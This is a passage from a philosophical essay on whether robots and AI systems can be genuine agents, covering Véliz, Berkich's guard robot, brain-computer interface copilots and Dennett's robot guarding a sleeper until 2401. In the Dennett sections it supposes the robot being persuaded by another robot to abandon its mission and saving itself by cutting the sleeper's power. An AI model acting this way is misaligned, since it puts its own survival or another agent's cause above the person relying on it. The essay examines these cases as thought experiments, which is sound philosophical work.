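Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, gives a different reason for doubting that Semler's robot could be a moral agent. She calls algorithms a kind of functional moral zombie, because they may behave as moral agents do without feeling anything. She argues that one has to know from experience what pain is to understand what it means to hurt somebody. An algorithm's "values" are at most items on a list, perhaps with numerical weights. Véliz concludes that "entities that do not feel cannot value", and so can't act for moral reasons.

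Véliz also thinks that feeling supplies motivation, because people considering an action are moved by imagining the pleasure or pain it might cause. Semler replies first that people don't always act for the sake of how they will feel. Most philosophers reject the theory that they always do, and Kant thought that a person could do the right thing simply because it was right. Semler also replies that a robot could want people to be well off, and this desire could move it to help them. The robot might even be less selfish than a person, since it would get no enjoyment from satisfying its own desires.

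Semler's first answer leaves part of Véliz's point unanswered. A woman who sits up all night with a sick friend may not be thinking about her own feelings, but she still feels concern for the friend. Véliz can say that caring requires feeling even when the carer expects nothing in return. So Semler has to rely on her second answer, which depends on her view that a desire is any state that functions as one. If wanting something also requires that it matter to the one who wants it, the robot may not want anything.

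They also disagree about how much experience moral understanding takes. Véliz says only that people need some acquaintance with pleasure and pain, not that they must have felt every kind of pain. Semler doubts that a little acquaintance contributes much. Having been sad doesn't make someone understand depression, and people can see why it is wrong to hurt an octopus even if they can't imagine what it feels. She admits that her examples all involve conscious people and that no known being has moral understanding without consciousness. She calls her claim that one could "speculative" to some extent.

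Even if Véliz is right about all this, premise 3 does not follow. Toddlers act intentionally before they have any moral concepts, and a robot might pick up a cup for reasons that have nothing to do with morality. Her claim about valuing would show that the robot couldn't act at all only if it extended to every kind of goal, including moving a cup to the sink.

Semler also considers the objection that only conscious intentional actions make an agent a genuine source. She replies that anyone who holds this view must explain what is special about those actions, and risks excluding much of what people do without awareness, such as pressing the brake while driving. The objector could answer that drivers are conscious and could become aware of pressing it, but this answer relies on Searle's connection principle and faces the same difficulties.

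One can hold that intentions do not need consciousness and also that existing machines lack them. Semler's doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), argues that the AI systems of the time did not act intentionally because they had no mental states. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, think that a bacterium swimming towards food shows basic agency without consciousness. But they deny that the AI systems of the time had such agency, mainly because people had fixed the systems' objectives in advance.

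### When the dispute is only about a word

Some of these disagreements disappear if everyone stops using the word "intention". Suppose a kitchen robot has a state that specifies where a cup should end up, steers the arm there, and stops the arm if the tea is too hot. Semler could call this state an intention. Someone who thinks intentions must be linked to experience could call it a control state. If they agree about what the state does, what it is about and whether the robot feels anything, they disagree only about the name.

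Much of the argument over unconscious processing in people is about words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that both sides agree that unconscious states affect behaviour, respond to things in the world and involve no experience. They also agree that it can be useful to treat these states as if they represented something. They disagree about whether the states qualify as intentional. The dispute about whether a sleeper has beliefs, or only a brain that is ready to produce them, may also be partly about words.

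Véliz and Semler disagree about more than words, because they could agree on a name for the robot's control states and still differ over whether anything matters to the robot. Bayne's claim about central coordination is also substantive, because if it is true, there are limits to what engineers could build without consciousness.

Premise 3 depends mainly on whether physical and functional facts can settle what a state is about. If they can for a person, it is hard to see why they never could for a robot. If they can't, supporters of phenomenal intentionality will say that experience settles it, so the robot's states are about nothing until somebody interprets them. Daniel Dennett, who rejects original intentionality altogether, would say that a person's states are no different from the robot's.

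## A spring gun, a guard robot and a remote-controlled android: tools and derived agency

Ted is a survivalist who keeps his gun pointed at the door of his shack in case anyone tries to come in. After twenty hours he nods off and wakes a few seconds later, horrified that he was defenceless. So he rigs strings and pulleys that fire the gun into the middle of the doorway whenever the door opens, and gets on with his life.

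Don Berkich tells this story in *Wolf's Argument and the Problem of Original Agency*. He thinks the contraption has only derived agency, because it can kill only to the extent that Ted built it to. If it shoots the postman, Ted belongs in a secure psychiatric hospital. Berkich argues that every machine is in the same position. If he is right, he has supplied the missing reason in the argument for "no" to move from "never a source" to "only an instrument". Consciousness plays no part in his argument, which would apply equally to a machine that had experiences, because having a designer is enough to disqualify it.

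### The guard robot

In Berkich's second case, Ted is also a rich and brilliant roboticist. He builds R2D3, which looks like a dustbin on wheels and has three arms that end in automatic guns. The robot turns its cameras towards anything that moves, scans for a face and compares it with a database of friends. It classifies anyone without a close enough match as a foe, and Ted keeps making the test stricter as his paranoia deepens. The robot also adds people to the database as friends if Ted opens the door himself and talks to them in a normal tone. This keeps the postman safe, but one day he falls ill, and R2D3 kills his substitute.

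Berkich stipulates that R2D3 has not malfunctioned. He thinks putting the robot in a psychiatric hospital would be as silly as putting the strings and pulleys in one. People should disable both, but only to prevent more deaths.

He is right about the hospital, but this is a test of moral responsibility, and agency may require less. If Ted had kept a vicious dog and it had killed the substitute, we would blame Ted and not the dog, though the dog would still have attacked the man.

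The two devices also differ in guidance. The spring gun fires into the middle of the doorway whether a burglar or a gust of wind has opened the door. R2D3 tracks its target, so it would presumably adjust its aim if the man stepped aside. Ted makes none of these adjustments and may be asleep. He had intentions in action while he was building the robot, but they ended when he stopped work. He now has only something like a prior intention that strangers should die. So if anything guides the shot, R2D3 does. But a thermostat also makes corrections, and few people think it has intentions.

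### The android

Berkich developed these cases in response to an android that Susan Wolf imagined in *The Importance of Free Will* (1981). Wolf asked whether it is rational to feel gratitude or resentment towards someone whose behaviour is fully determined. She called such feelings reactive attitudes, and contrasted them with the objective attitude that a mechanic takes towards a car. Her android looks and behaves exactly like a human, but a programmer controls all its choices and thoughts, if it has any, from day to day or even from moment to moment. Wolf concluded that only the objective attitude fits the facts, because the android is "only a vehicle for carrying out the plans" of its programmer.

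Berkich replies that Wolf's programmer is an operator. To make the android pass for a person, the programmer would have to receive whatever its cameras and microphones picked up and keep sending back instructions. The android would then be like the remotely operated vehicles used on the ocean floor or in nuclear reactors. If it insulted you, resentment would make sense, because the operator would be the one insulting you. Berkich adds a variation in which the operator is a brain in a vat that can see, hear and act only through the android. Locking up only this brain would be as pointless as locking up only the android when it has an ordinary operator.

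Berkich seems right that the operator is the source of what the android does. One of Wolf's comparisons shows that the android's lack of experience isn't the reason. She likens the android to a human being whose thoughts and movements a magician completely controls. That person might feel everything, but the magician would still be the source of what their body did.

The programmers of most robots instead write instructions in advance and then leave the machine alone. Berkich says that if a robot of this kind behaved exactly like a human being, there would be no reason to take the objective attitude towards it, because whatever makes people think they are responsible agents would be equally true of the robot. This is hard to reconcile with his later argument, which implies that such a robot would not be an agent no matter how it behaved.

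### The argument from design

Slightly reworded, the argument in *Wolf's Argument and the Problem of Original Agency* runs as follows.

1. Necessarily, every agent has original agency.
2. Necessarily, anything that somebody designed and programmed has only derived agency.
3. Necessarily, nothing with only derived agency has original agency.
4. Every machine must have a designer and a programmer.
5. So no machine can be an agent.

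The conclusion follows, and the third premise is true by definition, but the second is a problem because "derived" could mean two things. A sheepdog's habit of circling the flock derives from its breeders and trainers in the sense that they caused it, but the dog does the circling. The android's insult derives from the operator in a stronger sense, since the operator does the insulting. Everything designed plausibly has derived agency in the causal sense. But Berkich needs the stronger sense, and the android example doesn't show that it applies to ordinary robots, because he has just insisted that operating a machine differs from programming one.

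One objection Berkich considers is that some machines design and program other machines. He replies that the later machines' agency is then merely derived "two or more times removed". This reply assumes that the first machine had no agency of its own. If R2D3 built a second robot, Berkich could trace that robot's agency back to Ted only by relying on premise 2 for R2D3, which is the premise in dispute.

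Other machines learn through reward and punishment, or develop through a directed form of evolution. Berkich answers that their agency derives from whoever rewards, punishes or directs them. But people have bred sheepdogs and trained them with rewards for centuries, so by this reasoning sheepdogs would have only derived agency too. Berkich could reply that dogs were agents before anybody bred or trained them. In that case, training and selective breeding do not make agency derivative, and he has to name something else that does.

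Berkich's last reply concerns machines that surprise their designers. R2D3 might have spared the substitute postman, to Ted's astonishment. Berkich says the credit would belong to Ted, since "complicated and adaptive design is nonetheless designed". He is right that surprise proves little, since dice also surprise the people who make them. But the objector asked why having a designer should prevent the robot from acting, and Berkich only repeats that it has one. Ted could deserve praise for building a robot that spared the man even if sparing him was the robot's own action.

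Berkich himself gives evidence against premise 4 in *Machine Intentions*, where he is more sympathetic to machines. He describes a wind-up toy car that follows a route determined by the notches on a plastic disk, and complains that sceptics think of all programming as carving notches. But programmers can also let programs mutate, discard the failures and copy the successes, until they have a working program that they don't understand. "Strictly speaking, there is no programmer for such programs", he writes, and he thinks much the same of programs that write further programs using information from a robot's sensors. One could save premise 4 by counting whoever sets up such a process as the programmer, but then premise 2 must cover them as well, and its defender must again explain the case of the sheepdog.

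The same paper discusses a better reason for thinking that machines can't act. In 1981, the philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker argued that to form an intention is to think, with endorsement, something like "I shall do A". This requires a first-person perspective, the kind Perry needed to realise that he was the shopper making the mess. In her view, machines can't form intentions because they have only third-person information, and no amount of it can produce a first-person perspective.

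Berkich replies that Baker's standard is too high even for people. A caveman who had to think "I shall climb this tree" before running from a sabre-toothed tiger would probably not survive. Berkich prefers Davidson's account, on which the caveman needs only to want safety and to believe that climbing will provide it. Like Cappelen and Dever, Berkich thinks the caveman can do this without thinking of himself as "I". Baker later accepted a less demanding first-person perspective for simpler agents. She said that a dog digging up a bone reasons from its own point of view without any concept of itself. She also came to think that being made for a purpose is not a defect in an artefact. Having a designer no longer seems to be the obstacle for robots, but Berkich says that it would take further argument to show that they have wants or beliefs.

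### What using a tool involves

In *Artificial Agency and the Game of Semantic Extension*, Fossa criticises the simple view that people use tools as means to goals they have set themselves. Fossa thinks this view ignores how much tools and their surroundings shape what people do with them, and that calling a self-driving car a mere tool, like a hammer or a dishwasher, leaves something out. Asking four separate questions about who does what makes it clearer what is missing.

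| | Who sets the goal? | Who makes the plan? | Who corrects errors? | Whose standards decide what counts as failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hammer** | The carpenter | The carpenter | The carpenter | The carpenter's |
| **Remote-controlled vehicle** | The operator | The operator | The operator, through its cameras | The operator's |
| **Programmed device, such as R2D3** | Ted | Ted in outline, R2D3 in detail | R2D3 corrects its aim, but learns from Ted whom to spare | Ted's |
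| **Human assistant** | The employer, though the assistant takes it on | The assistant | The assistant | The employer's and the assistant's own |

The two middle columns have been changing for a long time. Berkich mentions the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity. Mission control told them where to go, but the rovers mapped the ground, compared the obstacles and slopes on possible routes, and picked one. An assistant whose employer sends her to collect a parcel does much the same.

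The first column cannot separate tools from sources, because the assistant also got her goal from somebody else. Her ability to refuse does not explain the difference either, because a conscript may have no real chance to refuse, yet the marching is still the conscript's own action.

In *AI Narrative Breakdown*, Rehak (2025) defends the view that AI systems are tools whose so-called intentions come from outside. Rehak's evidence is that manufacturers and operators modify any system that fails to serve its purpose. But employers also retrain human assistants who keep getting things wrong. To distinguish the two, Rehak's point must be that an AI system has no standard of its own by which it could fail. Rehak's separate claim that agency involves a moment of conscious decision would rule out some of what people do absent-mindedly.

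R2D3 was correct, according to its program, to shoot the substitute postman, because his face matched nobody in the database. Shooting him may still have been a mistake given what Ted wanted, since Ted had been pleased with himself for protecting the regular postman. Neither verdict is obviously the robot's own, and it may not have one. The assistant, by contrast, can be annoyed with herself for bringing back the wrong parcel, even if her employer never notices.

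Some philosophers think a machine can easily have this kind of standard. Longin (2020), in *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, uses a theory by Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues that sets three conditions for minimal agency. An agent must be distinct from its environment, be the source of its interaction with that environment, and regulate the interaction by its own norms. Longin thinks all AI systems trivially meet the last condition because their developers program them to pursue a goal, such as making fewer errors. But Longin also says that the system must generate the norms itself, and it is hard to see how a goal installed by developers could trivially meet that requirement. The next case, a robot that protects a sleeper, raises the question of whether a designer's goal could become the machine's own.

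### A cursor with two pilots

Some cases don't fit neatly into the table because a person and a machine share the work closely. A brain-computer interface, for example, turns brain activity into the movements of a cursor or a robotic arm. Traditionally, the user has to steer all the way. This is frustrating when the signals are noisy, as they are when electrodes sit on the scalp rather than in the brain, so some researchers have added software that helps steer.

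Johannes Lee, Jonathan Kao and their colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, tested such software in *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (2025). According to UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025), three of the four participants had no motor impairments and the fourth was paralysed from the waist down. All four wore electrode caps. The paralysed man tried to move his left leg to send the cursor left, his right leg to send it right and both legs to send it up, and he kept still to send it down. In one task, he had to move the cursor to one of eight targets and hold it there for half a second.

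According to an earlier version of the paper, *Non-invasive brain-machine interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2024), the software received the cursor's position and the movements that a decoder had extracted from the man's brain activity. It used these to estimate how likely he was to be aiming for each target, and at every time step it pulled the cursor towards the more likely ones. Lee and colleagues had trained it in a simulation that rewarded it for moving the cursor towards the correct target.

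*Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, a review of the field, reports that with this help the participants without impairments hit targets at 2.1 times their usual rate, and the paralysed man at 3.9 times his. Much of the improvement came at the end of the movement. In the 2024 version, the median time between first touching a target and settling on it fell from 4.74 seconds to 0.05 seconds, while the time taken to first touch the target did not change significantly.

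In the other main task, participants used a robotic arm to move four blocks to four crosses in a particular order. They steered the arm, and the software used a camera to find the blocks and crosses. When the arm came within 2.54 centimetres of a suitable place, the software made it grasp or release a block. The paralysed man got 93% of the blocks to the right crosses, and typically took about six and a half minutes to move all four. In a simpler version with one block at a time, he succeeded in 10 of 32 attempts with the software and in none of 32 without it.

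These results come from one patient. The supplement to the 2025 paper mentions two other people with paraplegia who did not take part in the full study because the decoder worked poorly for them. Eduardo Fernández, a bioengineer who commented on the study in Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis* (2025), noted that it had no control group and did not use everyday tasks. He also said the software helps users without taking control away from them.

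Whether Fernández is right about control depends on whose intention guides the cursor over the last centimetre, where the software does much of the steering. The man wants to hit the top target. The software isn't set to favour any of the eight targets, and steers towards the top one only because he seems to be heading there. He also stays ready to correct the movement and can try to steer the cursor back if it drifts towards the wrong target, much as Frankfurt's coasting driver can reach for the brake. So his intention guides the whole movement, even where the software makes most of the small adjustments.

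Kelley's account of control leads to the same answer for a different reason. The man knows about the software and relies on it as a means, so the hit is still his even though the software helped. Two agents can share control in this way, as in the case of the mind-reading doctor, but the doctor has aims. The software shares control in the same sense only if its estimate of where the man is heading counts as an aim of its own; otherwise, it is only part of what he uses.

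The answer changes when the software makes a mistake. On one of the man's early trials, the arm picked up the wrong block, and on two occasions it failed to put a block down on a cross it had reached. At the time, the software selected blocks partly by the direction in which the man was steering, and nothing suggests that it failed to follow its rule. Picking up that block was a mistake because he was trying to move a different one. So the man's standards determined what counted as failure, but he did not intentionally pick up the wrong block, just as Mrs GP did not intentionally take her brother's ice cream.

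Users' sense of control over such a system is poor evidence of who is guiding it. *Consent in flux* cites interviews with nine people who had used brain-computer interfaces. One of them, Nicole, said that after a couple of days' training she went from saying that she had moved the robotic arm to saying "I moved my arm". Another got cross with themselves when the system produced a wrong command. But all seven participants in another study, *Motor imagery-based brain-computer interfaces*, felt they had only partial or low control, and some suspected that the computer was doing part of the work. Software can strengthen or weaken this sense of control. Douglas, Di Vincenzo and colleagues (2026), in *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces*, warn that highly automated systems make users feel less empowered. Yet *Agency-preserving robotic assistance for grasp slip recovery in body-powered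 prostheses* describes experiments in which people felt more in control when a robot's help improved their performance, even if they knew about the help. They may have been judging their control partly by their success.

Software can control even more of the movement. In *NI-ACT*, Li, Lee and colleagues (2026) read a brief neural signal only once per task and left every later correction to a program controlling a simulated arm. Three coloured cubes lay in front of the arm, and nothing in the scene indicated which one to grasp. In the best version, the arm lifted the correct cube in 81% of 132 scenes. When Li and colleagues substituted a signal for a different direction, the arm switched cubes accordingly.

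The brain signals came from recordings of monkeys reaching for targets in earlier experiments. The monkeys had never seen the cubes and had no intentions about them, so they did not set the goal that the program carried out. The researchers had paired the direction of each monkey's reach with the direction of a cube, so the signal selected a cube roughly as a coin toss might have. A brain signal can therefore determine what a machine does without the brain's owner being the source of the action.

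Suppose a paralysed woman used the same system live, knowing how it worked and wanting the red cube. Her intention would be about the right object, but she could not redirect the arm once the program had read her signal, because the program then holds the goal fixed. An archer can't guide an arrow after releasing it either, but still hits the target intentionally, and the woman would likewise get the cube intentionally. Unlike an arrow, though, the robotic arm could correct its course. Her intention would explain why the arm went for the red cube, but it would not guide the fingers around it.

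### Instruments that act

People can be instruments too. Suppose a poisoner replaces the medicine in a syringe with poison, and an unsuspecting nurse injects the patient. The poisoner has used the nurse to commit a murder. But the nurse gives the injection on purpose, watching the needle and keeping her hand steady. She is the source of the injection, though she doesn't intend to kill anyone. If the poisoner had seized her hand and pressed the plunger with it, she would have been an instrument in the way a hammer is.

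A tool can therefore also be the source of an action. The poisoner's plan is the same in both versions, and the nurse serves it equally well. She acts in only one of them, because she guides her own hand only in that one. R2D3 is Ted's tool, but it may or may not be the source of the shot. The claim that it is "only an instrument" depends on the claim that it lacks intentions of its own, and so on premises 2 and 3 of the argument for "no". Having a designer supports those premises only if it prevents a machine's states from having content or goals of their own.

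Rehak worries that calling AI systems agents diverts attention from the organisations that build and use them. This is a reasonable worry about how people talk, but those organisations can remain just as responsible even if the systems are agents. The poisoner is no less guilty if the nurse also acted, and Ted would still belong in the hospital if R2D3 were the source of the shot.

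## A robot built to protect a sleeper for four centuries: whether designed beings can have goals of their own

A drinks machine built to detect American quarters becomes a detector of quarter-balboas once people in Panama use it as one. According to Daniel Dennett, if a Panamanian franchise owner picked the machine because it accepts quarter-balboas, the first one it accepts is already a correct detection. If the machine arrived by mistake, its first acceptance means nothing until somebody sees a use for it. Dennett (1993) explains in *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality* that he deliberately chose such a simple device because everyone agrees that only people's purposes make some of its acceptances mistakes. He then challenges his opponents to say how a person is different.

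Jerry Fodor and John Searle think people differ greatly from the drinks machine. Suppose Jones looks out of the window and thinks he sees a horse. Somebody then moves him, without his knowledge, to a planet of "schmorses", which look just like horses but are another kind of animal, and he sees one of those. Fodor and Searle would say there is a fact about whether Jones now mistakenly believes he is seeing a horse, and that this fact doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation. Dennett thinks that, as with the drinks machine, no deeper fact settles which of two readings of Jones's state is right if his history and surroundings support both equally well.

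### Asleep until 2401

In Dennett's main thought experiment, you want to see the twenty-fifth century, and the only way to get there is to hibernate in a capsule until 2401. Something has to power and protect the capsule, and you can't count on your distant descendants to do it. A fixed installation in a good location might work, but it couldn't move if someone wanted to build a motorway through it. So you build a giant robot that can seek out energy and avoid danger, and you put the capsule inside. Dennett compares the installation to a plant and the robot to an animal.

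Since you will be unconscious, the robot has to make its own plans. If other people build robots for the same purpose, yours will have to compete with them for energy, water and lubricants, so it should be able to judge when an alliance is worth the risk. It will also need to monitor its own states and report what it takes them to mean. Unlike the drinks machine, which has no view about which coin it detects, the robot might have firm opinions about what it is looking for.

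The robot's projects may eventually diverge from yours. It works out secondary goals from its main goal of preserving you, and some of these may keep it busy for a century, while some may be bad ideas. Another robot might persuade it to put a different cause ahead of your survival, and your robot might destroy itself as a result.

Don Berkich would say that the robot has only derived agency, because somebody designed it. Dennett's opponents similarly claim that the robot only behaves as if it were deciding and planning, and that its states mean something only because its job is to protect the sleeper.

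### Survival machines

Dennett replies that people are in the same position as the robot. The biologist Richard Dawkins described living things as "survival machines" that natural selection has built to preserve genes. Genes can't respond quickly to their surroundings, so they depend on bodies and brains that can. But people pursue projects that do nothing for their genes, as when a couple decides not to have children.

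1. Either a system's intentionality is derived if some process designed the system to serve ends other than its own, or it is not derived for that reason.
2. If it is, human intentionality is derived too, because natural selection shaped people to preserve genes.
3. If it is not, the robot's having a designer is no reason to call its intentionality derived.

Dennett accepts that human intentionality is derived, and says that a shopping list in someone's head has no more intrinsic meaning than one on paper. If he is right, premise 2 of the argument for "no", which requires original intentionality, must be false, since people clearly do act intentionally when they reach for cups. The robot's derived content might then be good enough for action too. Someone who thinks human intentionality is original can keep premise 2, but must then find something other than design that disqualifies the robot.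 Showing that design doesn't rule out intentions doesn't prove that the robot has them, just as it doesn't prove that a clock has goals.

The word "derived" is also ambiguous. It can describe where a state's content came from or what that content depends on now, and the robot and the drinks machine differ in the second respect. The machine's content depends on its current users, which is why moving it to Panama makes a difference. But you can't give the robot's states a new meaning while you are asleep. If another robot persuades yours to join a new cause in 2250, your robot's plans will presumably be about that cause, whatever you wanted. Premise 2 is more plausible as a claim about what content depends on now, because a state that got its content from a designer might no longer need anyone to interpret it.

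### Is there a fact about what a person means?

Many philosophers reject Dennett's view of people because people seem to know what they mean. Saul Kripke, discussing Wittgenstein's puzzle about following rules, considers whether a person means addition by "plus" or some other operation that has given the same answers so far. He finds it bizarre to suggest that people know only indirectly which one they mean.

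Fodor looked for the fact in causation. Someone who mistakes a cow for a horse may say "horse", but cows have this effect only because the word is already connected with horses. Horses would cause people to say "horse" even if cows never did. Fodor concludes that the word is about horses, so applying it to a cow is a mistake. Dennett asks why the word is not about horses and anything else on four legs that looks like one, in which case there was no mistake. He thinks Fodor can rule this out only by introspection or by asking what the word is for, and the second appeals to purposes again.

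Dennett also imagines a tribe that uses the word "glug" for the explosive gas in their marshes. The only such gas they have ever encountered is methane. When a visitor shows them acetylene, a different hydrocarbon, they call it glug. Dennett thinks there is no fact about whether they are wrong, because nothing in their past use of the word settles it.

He may be right about acetylene, but the example supports only limited indeterminacy, since "glug" certainly doesn't mean "mosquito". As with the cup and the collection of cup parts, limited indeterminacy might not matter for action. So even if human thoughts are more definite than Dennett allows, his opponents need to explain why only content that definite could guide an action. Searle could appeal to his connection principle, but it concerns consciousness and would apply equally to a robot that nobody designed.

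### Hearts, wings and corkscrews

Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines*, attacks the comparison between natural selection and a designer. He begins with a dispute among philosophers of biology. Elliott Sober argues that selection only eliminates and never creates. Suppose an animal has two offspring, only one of them with a useful new trait. The one without it dies, and the other has a daughter who inherits the trait. Mutation and inheritance explain why the daughter has it, and her uncle's death seems irrelevant. Karen Neander replies that selection does help to explain traits when its effects accumulate over generations. Nanay points out that Dennett needs Neander to be right.

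Even that would not be enough, because one thing can partly explain another without the second deriving from the first. Nanay's shirt is white partly because he didn't spill coffee on it that morning, but nobody would say that its colour derives from his not spilling coffee. He argues that when people call a computer's intentionality derived, they mean that the programmer's work is sufficient to explain what the computer is supposed to do. A corkscrew is for opening bottles because somebody designed it, or others like it, for that purpose.

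Because selection acted on your ancestors' hearts rather than yours, Dennett has to explain what your heart is for by saying that it belongs to the same type as theirs. Nanay thinks he can't do so without arguing in a circle. If hearts are defined as whatever has the function of pumping blood, the explanation assumes the function it was meant to explain. Shape can't define the type, because a fish's heart differs from a mammal's and a malformed heart is still a heart. The remaining option, descent through copied genes, fails too, because an eagle's wing descends in this way from the foreleg of an ancient amphibian, and a wing and a foreleg are different types of thing. Counting only recent ancestors doesn't help, since the eagle's eye seems to be the same type of thing as the amphibian's. The difference is that selection kept favouring eyes for the same job while forelimbs took on a new one,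 so the explanation relies on function again.

Dennett could reply that this circularity is harmless, because we can say what selection favoured in the eagle's ancestors without assuming anything about what this eagle's wing is for. But if Nanay is right, Dennett can't use natural selection to show that human intentionality is derived in the way a computer's is.

That would still leave open whether everything the robot does has derived intentionality. By Nanay's standard, your work would have to be enough to explain what each of the robot's plans is for. It may be enough when the robot dams a river to power your capsule, since the dam serves the mission you gave it. It is much less clear that it's enough after another robot has talked yours out of that mission. Nanay says that his argument doesn't show that computers can't think, and that finding out whether they can requires looking at how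 they work.

### A designer with nothing in mind

A simpler objection is that natural selection has no intentions to pass on. Dennett admits that deriving human meaning from genes, which have meaning only metaphorically, looks embarrassing. He answers that selection can favour something for one reason rather than another, as it favoured hearts for pumping blood, without representing either reason. He agrees that selection has no foresight, but sees only a difference of degree between it and dull, habit-bound engineers. This is hard to accept, because even a dull engineer can want a bridge that does not yet exist.

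The objection does little to show that the robot lacks goals. If natural selection has no intentionality, people did not borrow the content of their thoughts from it, so a process without intentionality can produce beings that have it. Suppose that an identical robot evolved on a distant planet. The two robots work in the same way, so anyone who says that only the evolved one could have goals of its own has to explain why being designed on purpose, rather than produced by selection, would rule them out.

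### Norms that come from staying alive

Biologically minded philosophers look at how a system maintains itself. In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) set out the three conditions that Longin later applied to AI.

An agent must first be an individual in its own right. A pen, a lamp and a table form a "workplace" only because people find it convenient to group them. A cell is an individual because its chemical reactions make the membrane that holds them together. More generally, Barandiaran and colleagues require a network of processes in which each depends on at least one other, enables at least one other, and would tend to run down if isolated from the rest.

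The second condition is that the agent must be the active side of its interaction with the environment. Let *S* be the state of the agent, *E* the state of the environment, and *Q* the conditions under which they affect each other:

dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

These equations treat the two sides alike. The asymmetry comes from a third equation, in which the agent changes some of the conditions, *p*, during an interval *T*:

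Δp = H_T(S), where p is part of Q

Someone diving off a cliff and someone falling off it drop in much the same way, and gravity causes most of the movement in both cases. But the diver's muscles changed the conditions by launching the dive. A gliding bird also acts, by making small adjustments as the wind carries it.

Third, the agent must regulate the interaction by norms of its own. The tremors of Parkinson's disease come from the patient's body but aren't regulated by any norm of the patient's. Norms require the possibility of failure, so a planet obeying the law of gravity isn't following a norm, but a cell can fail to stay alive. Because a cell has to keep doing things to exist, some changes are good or bad for it regardless of what any observer wants. A kitten being warmed by its mother benefits by its own norms, but the mother is acting, not the kitten. A bacterium swimming towards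 food meets all three conditions, none of which is defined in terms of experience.

*Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models* (2024) restates the theory in terms of sources, so that a system becomes the source of an action by regulating its interactions according to norms that come from keeping itself in existence. *A Matter of Time* (2026) points out that a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all be stable, but the norms for their persistence have different origins. According to *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an organism's need to maintain itself also gives its surroundings meaning, and it perceives what supports or threatens it.

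### The robot runs low on energy

Suppose that in 2200 the robot's batteries are running down and it sets off for a sunny plain. This resembles a bacterium's search for food, but a bacterium without energy soon falls apart. The robot might stand in a field with flat batteries for ten years and start again when somebody recharged it, because its steel legs last whether or not it keeps walking. On the biological view, it would then be searching for energy only because you wanted it to.

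A machine that has to last four centuries will probably need repairs. Suppose the robot makes its own spare parts. Energy runs its workshop, the workshop replaces its worn motors, and the motors carry the robot to more energy. This makes it much closer to the kind of network that Barandiaran and colleagues describe. They hold that life is sufficient for agency but not necessary, so being made of steel doesn't rule the robot out, but they exclude systems that satisfy only norms imposed from outside.

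The self-repairing robot would seem to have one norm that you chose, keeping the capsule cold, and another that follows from how it is organised, keeping itself going. During a long winter, the robot might be able to save itself by cutting off the capsule's power. You would call that a failure, but by the norm of self-maintenance it would be a success. The biological view therefore has the odd consequence that the robot's own goal would be its survival, which you cared about only as a means, while the purpose you built it for would not be its own.

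You could prevent this conflict by making the robot shut down permanently if you die. Keeping you alive would then be a condition of its continued existence, just as finding energy is. Barandiaran and colleagues might say that the norm still comes from you, since you installed the switch for your own benefit. But they accept that individuals can internalise norms that began outside them, as people do with social norms. People also have needs they didn't choose, such as the need for food. A similar question arises for software that has to pay fees to persist on a public blockchain, a shared digital ledger. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) discusses a proposal that leaves open whether the need to pay could become an intrinsic norm or would remain one that designers had imposed.

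Another problem is who decides where the system ends. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that even on a version of the 2009 conditions, whether something is an agent depends on a frame of reference, which includes the choice of boundary. Barandiaran and colleagues meant their first condition to set the boundary without an observer choosing it, and it gives a fairly clear answer for your robot. In the original description, the capsule depends on the robot but not the reverse, so you are part of the robot's environment. Adding the shutdown switch may make you part of the robot, which seems strange but doesn't depend on anyone's point of view.

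Passing the biological test would not give the robot intentions, since a bacterium passes it and few people think bacteria intend anything. It is also doubtful that every goal has to serve survival, since a hunger striker's goal is her own even though it threatens her life. Barandiaran and colleagues allow for this by saying that habits and patterns of brain activity can also maintain themselves, and can have norms that don't reduce to staying alive. If so, a robot whose habits sustained one another in the right way might have norms of its own even if it made none of its own spare parts.

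### Professor Plum and Ernie

Even if a designed being's goals are its own, its designer's plans might still prevent it from acting. Buckareff (2025) sets out Derk Pereboom's best-known argument in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*. The argument consists of four cases in which Professor Plum kills Ms White for selfish reasons.

1. Neuroscientists press a button just before Plum starts to deliberate. This makes him reason more selfishly, and so guarantees that he will decide to kill White.
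2. Neuroscientists created Plum and programmed him to reason selfishly much of the time, but they don't interfere afterwards.
3. Strict training at home and in his community made Plum reason in this way.
4. Plum is an ordinary person in a deterministic world, where earlier events and the laws of nature settle everything that happens.

Pereboom argues that Plum isn't free or morally responsible in the first case, and that no difference between one case and the next could make him so. If that is right, he isn't responsible in the fourth case either, and nobody is responsible for anything in a deterministic world.

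The robot resembles Plum in Pereboom's second case, where he is programmed. But Pereboom's argument is about responsibility, and he means Plum to be acting intentionally in all four cases. A programmed Plum could therefore guide the killing, and be its source in that sense, without being to blame for it. This is easier to see in the third case, where Plum's upbringing shapes his character. Formosa and colleagues compare current AI systems to people who grew up under severe oppression, because both get their values from outside and can't critically revise them. Such people may lack full autonomy, but they still act.

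Buckareff thinks that Plum doesn't act at all in the first case. He compares it to a case like that of the mind-reading doctor, in which somebody else produces the movement a person intended. Plum intends to make up his mind, but the neuroscientists guide the process to the outcome they want. An implant that replaced a damaged part of Plum's brain and only helped him reach decisions would be different, because it would have no plans for him. Pereboom can answer that everyday events, such as hearing that one's team has lost, also affect people without taking away their agency. Either way, Buckareff restricts the argument to direct manipulation, so it doesn't apply to the robot, which the sleeper can't control from inside the capsule.

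Turyn (2026) suggests in *Masked Abilities and the Four-Case Manipulation Argument* that the neuroscientists who manipulate Plum mask his rational abilities. He still has them, but they don't work as they otherwise would. A robot with a secret override might have the same problem, but a robot whose abilities nobody blocked would not.

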